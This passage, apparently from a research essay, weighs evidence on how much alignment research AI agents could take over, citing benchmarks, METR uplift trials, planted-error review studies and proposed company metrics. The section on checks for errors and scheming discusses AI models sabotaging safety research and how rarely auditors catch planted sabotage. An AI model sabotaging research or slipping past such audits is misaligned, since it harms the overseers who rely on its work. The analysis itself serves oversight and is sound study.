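No developer appears to have published such a test, but two benchmarks resemble it. In *FIRE-Bench* (February 2026), agents tried to rediscover published findings about how language models behave. On the 30 main tasks, the best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed findings and false ones, and their scores varied a lot from run to run. Most failures came from planning the research, especially designing controls, and from drawing conclusions from the evidence. Far fewer came from coding. Newer agents may do better, but AI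 would need to be good at planning and drawing conclusions to go from doing half of the research to nine tenths.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes three similar tasks based on papers that ICLR, a leading conference, chose for oral presentation in 2025 and 2026. One task was to find out whether agents trained by a certain kind of reinforcement learning form internal plans. The AI systems doing the research received the question and the materials needed to study it, such as trained models, but not the original findings.

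If a paper was in the model's training data, an agent may reproduce its finding even when the instructions omit it. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers. An easier substitute for Clymer's test would be to do the same with many more alignment papers, including conceptual ones, shortly before their release. The agents would still be given the question, though, so the test would not show whether they could have chosen it.

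### Trials with alignment researchers

A controlled trial could measure how many hours AI saves people on whole alignment projects. If AI halved the hours people spent without lowering quality, it must have done at least half of the original work, since instructing AI and checking its work only add to human hours. If hours fell tenfold, AI must have done at least nine tenths of the work on those projects. A smaller saving is weaker evidence of AI's share, because AI might have done most of the work while people spent the time saved on checking it.

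METR's second trial with software developers shows how a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up work can go wrong. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more.

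METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot whose design avoids both problems. Everyone used AI on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

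The pilot measured the gain from one model to the next rather than the share of work that could be delegated, and its task was not alignment research. But the same design would work well with alignment researchers if half of them did a crisp task and half a conceptual one. If each new model sped up only the crisp task, credence in the 90 percent hypothesis should fall. No such trial appears to have been published.

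A laboratory could also estimate the delegated share directly by drawing 100 hours at random from the records of alignment projects that people did without AI, then giving agents the task each hour belonged to. If agents matched the original standard for 60 of the 100 hours, the true share for those projects would probably be between 50 and 69 percent (95 percent confidence interval). If they matched it for 90 hours, the range would be 83 to 94 percent. Judging the conceptual hours would be as hard as in the blind test, but random sampling would prevent anyone from leaving them out.

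### Checks for errors and scheming

Some research may be good enough to use even if no one can tell that it is. Experimenters can test how well reviewers separate good work from bad by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Because the systems missed partly different errors, a laboratory could gain a lot by using several reviewers.

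All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This weakness is worrying for safety assessments, where the missing item could be the one test that would have revealed a problem. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch all 100 errors.

The evidence from AI safety research is less encouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers fully identified only 17 percent of the flaws planted in the research.

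Low catch rates for planted errors should reduce credence in the 90 percent hypothesis more than in the 50 percent one, because people can check an important experiment by rerunning it but can't check a conceptual argument that way. High catch rates on conceptual work would raise credence in the 90 percent hypothesis. But people planted these errors, and AI's own errors may be harder to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Current catch rates may therefore overestimate those for future AI research.

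The effect of scheming on each hypothesis would depend on which models did it. If a model good enough for conceptual research sabotaged real work unprompted, credence in the 90 percent hypothesis should fall substantially. Credence in the 50 percent hypothesis should fall less, because a laboratory could still give coding and experiments to an older model. Several groups have tested current models and found no confirmed sabotage. This mildly supports the 50 percent hypothesis, because current agents already do much of the coding and experimental work. It is weaker evidence for the 90 percent hypothesis, which requires testing a model that can do 90 percent of the research, and nobody has yet shown that any model can.

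### Tests with a score

Agents have already beaten human baselines on alignment benchmarks with clear scoring, so another such success would add little evidence. A benchmark with faults that take days to appear would be more informative, because agents could try far fewer methods. Success on it would strengthen the case for the 50 percent hypothesis, while failure would suggest that the earlier results depended on quick feedback.

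Transfer to production models is a better test of whether the agents' methods are useful, and the evidence so far is mixed. One method from Anthropic's April experiment made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In August, an agent did better on ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, it needed a hundredth to a thousandth of the data that published training procedures for open models use at the same stage.

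Credence in the 50 percent hypothesis should rise if companies repeatedly release models with fixes that agents found, and those fixes still work months later. This would be little evidence about whether AI can go from half of the research to nine tenths. If most such fixes fail outside small models, credence in both hypotheses should fall. The August researchers interpret their results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

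### Figures that companies could publish

On September 17, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published its own current figures, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to check them.

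Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic's proposal separates work on which AI "collaborates" with people from work that AI leads, making consequential decisions such as which direction the research should take. This distinction bears directly on the 90 percent hypothesis. If companies reported the two separately for their alignment teams, outsiders could see whether AI was taking over the choice of research questions or only the experiments. They would still need independent checks of the quality of the AI's work, since a company can let AI lead before AI is good at it.

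### Ways to misread the evidence

People can easily count the same evidence twice. Anthropic's April and August experiments both used versions of Claude Opus on scored problems, and they had a researcher in common. In the invented example, one success on scored problems raised credence in the 50 percent hypothesis from 60 to 82 percent. If, after that success, a second has a 95 percent chance when the hypothesis is true and an 80 percent chance when it is false, the second likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, and credence should rise to 84 percent. Treating the second success as independent would raise it to 93 percent.

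Another mistake is to treat self-reported productivity as a measure of output. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, seven respondents gave at least two answers implying that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Reports of a large speedup are therefore likely whether or not the speedup is real, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

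Badly designed questions have the same effect. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who at first gave a higher answer, which could have biased the result downwards.

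The choice of tasks can distort a measurement in either direction. Developers held back some tasks from METR's measurement, which made AI look less useful than it was. Researchers at a company are more likely to delegate the tasks that AI already does well, which makes AI look better.

Suppose an alignment team has 100 tasks of equal length, gives agents the 50 that look easiest, and accepts their results on 45 of them. The success rate is 90 percent, but the agents have done only 45 percent of the work. The result doesn't show whether they could have done any of the other 50. If the team had picked the 50 tasks at random, the same success rate would be strong evidence for the 50 percent hypothesis and fairly good evidence for the 90 percent one.
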